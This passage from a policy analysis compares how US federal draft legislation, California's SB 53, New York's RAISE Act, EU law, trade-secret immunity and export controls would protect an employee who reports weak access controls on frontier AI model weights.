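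In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its whistleblower section has the same recipients, 180-day rule and double back pay as S. 1792 but leaves out security vulnerabilities.

An employee reporting a gap would therefore have to connect it to a violation of federal law, or rely on a cross-reference to the federal employees' statute and its test of a substantial and specific danger. Courts applying that test consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A stolen frontier model could do enormous harm, but the employee couldn't easily say how likely that harm is or when it would happen.

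Another part of the draft would make it easier to show a violation. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. If the engineer's company had promised in its framework to restrict access to 40 accounts, it would be breaking federal law. The engineer would have a weaker case if the company had promised only "appropriate controls".

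Under the draft, companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, but the ban on state laws regulating AI development would apparently start at once. For much of that year, an employee might have neither a state nor a federal framework rule to rely on. The federal framework rule would also expire after three years. The whistleblower section has no expiry date, but after that rule expires, breaking the framework would no longer be a federal violation that an employee could report.

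The draft is stricter about actual thefts than California's law is. Unauthorised access to weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have 15 days to report it. Employees could also report incidents through a confidential channel at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which could show the reports only to staff with a specific need to know. That restriction protects exploitable detail better than anything in S. 1792. However, the centre's director would not have to read reports from the public, only those from developers. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, so the details might reach dozens more offices.

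The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft followed a new frontier AI bill in Illinois, so states are still adding rules that the draft might override. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill containing the part of the draft on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The whistleblower section apparently remains a draft.

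### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a company that has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A model counts as frontier under the law if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rules don't cover contractors, or employees in other jobs who notice a weakness. An engineer who reviews access to the weights has a good argument for being covered, because that work helps manage the risk of theft.

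A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

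Because the definition includes storage, a gap in weight security can qualify. The engineer would still have to reasonably believe that someone might steal the model and then use it for something on that scale. Losing the model wouldn't count, even if it cost $1 billion to train, because the harm has to come from what the model does.

It is usually easier to show that a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, has broken its published safety framework. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so the employee needn't predict a disaster. California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees in any job, may also apply. But that statute doesn't apply when a company acts against someone for breaking trade secret confidentiality, which is another reason to leave details out of the report.

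SB 53 treats a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or hurt. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a company's best model and study it for years, and the company would have no duty under this rule to tell the state. This is probably the law's biggest weakness on weight security, since the best time to respond to a theft is before anyone uses the model.

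SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates. Developers must tell their officers and directors about these reports at least once a quarter. A covered employee may therefore have a right to monthly updates even if the company's public policy promises less.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 treated the theft of weights as a reportable safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that largely copy the definitions in California's SB 53. Under the amended act, a theft must cause death or bodily injury to count. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally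 gives them 15 days.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but New York's general labour law is broader than California's. It protects current and former employees, and many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including any member of Congress.

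Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer. This isn't required if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or a supervisor already knows about the problem and won't correct it. The engineer has already told the responsible manager, so this condition shouldn't be an obstacle. It's harder to say whether the accounts pose a specific enough danger, and no court seems to have decided that for model weights.

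### Protection in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Weak security for the most capable models can itself breach the Act, so an employee in the EU doesn't need to find that the company broke a promise or predict how many people a stolen model might kill.

The Directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. If they are treated badly after reporting, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for doing so. They are also not liable for revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach, which gives them a reason to limit what they reveal. The engineer could justify telling the AI Office the number of accounts, but would find it harder to justify explaining how to copy the weights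 unnoticed.

Officials are also more likely to learn of thefts that injure no one. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. But companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, within five days.

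These protections depend on the member states' laws and courts. An employee in Paris or Dublin can use them, but much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London, outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law probably won't protect them from being fired in the US.

### The federal trade-secret immunity

Protection against dismissal doesn't necessarily stop a company from suing over what an employee revealed. Since 2016, a federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, and do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal.

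The immunity covers only reports made in confidence, which suits weight security because it protects a private meeting with an investigator but not a post on social media. However, the report must also concern a suspected violation of law. If the company has broken no law by giving 300 accounts access to its weights, a report about that access may fall outside the immunity, even if the employee tells only a cleared official.

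The employee only has to suspect a violation, not prove it. A breach of an SB 53 framework should be enough, as should a false statement to investors or a broken security term in a government contract. Naming the law in the summary would help establish the report's purpose. S. 1792 would protect reports of lawful security gaps, but it wouldn't directly solve the problem because it would leave the immunity in section 1833(b) unchanged. Congress could extend that immunity to those reports by adding one sentence.

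Even when the immunity applies, it doesn't stop the company from firing the employee, and it may not block a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the information. In a 2016 case, the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because nothing yet showed what was in the documents or how he planned to use them. An employee who takes an entire folder will have more trouble proving that reporting was the sole purpose than one who describes a single access review.

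A company may hesitate to sue someone for telling a senator that its security is poor, because the lawsuit would publicise the complaint and might force the company to produce its access records. But the threat of a lawsuit could still deter an employee who can't afford a lawyer.

### Export controls

American export rules restrict sending certain technology abroad. They also restrict sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States, which they treat as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. Whether the sender needs a licence depends on the technology and the country, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison.

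Controlled technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A statement that too many accounts can read the weights almost certainly doesn't qualify, but an annex containing training code or the design of an encryption system might. The rules can also change quickly. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw public access to two of its models.

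The rules also cover technology for developing software that evades a computer's defences, but they exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it, or for coordinating the repair, so that they can fix it. The rules would therefore treat explaining an attack method to the company's security team differently from explaining it to a foreign journalist.

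Before sending any technical detail, an employee should check where the recipient is and whether a foreign national will read it. This applies to the EU AI Office, a volunteer expert or a lawyer's assistant. The cleared staff of an intelligence committee are much safer recipients in this respect.

### One report under each law

Suppose the engineer's 40-account limit appears only in an internal policy, not in the company's published framework. Suppose also that the company has no intelligence contract, so the protections for intelligence contractors don't apply. The California and New York columns each apply if the engineer works in that state, and the EU column applies if the engineer works in a member state. "If catastrophic" and "if substantial danger" refer to what the engineer must reasonably believe.

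| Recipient | California | New York | EU | Trade-secret immunity | S. 1792, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible manager | If catastrophic | If substantial danger | Yes | Not normally needed | Yes |
| Outside board member | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not normally needed | Unclear |
| State attorney general | If catastrophic | If substantial danger | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Federal agency | If catastrophic | If substantial danger | No | Doubtful | Yes |
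| Member of Congress | Unclear | If substantial danger | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| EU AI Office | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Reporter | No | No | Only if the Directive's conditions for going public are met | No | No |

If the company had put the 40-account limit in its published framework, the risk to the weights would be the same, but the engineer would have considerably more protection in California. The engineer could report a violation of SB 53 to the manager, the attorney general or a federal agency without having to predict a catastrophe, and the trade-secret immunity would probably cover a confidential report to a state or federal official.

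An employee in California should therefore compare the gap with the company's published framework before deciding whom to tell. The framework is public, so reading it doesn't alert anyone. But companies have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because every specific promise gives employees something they can safely report.
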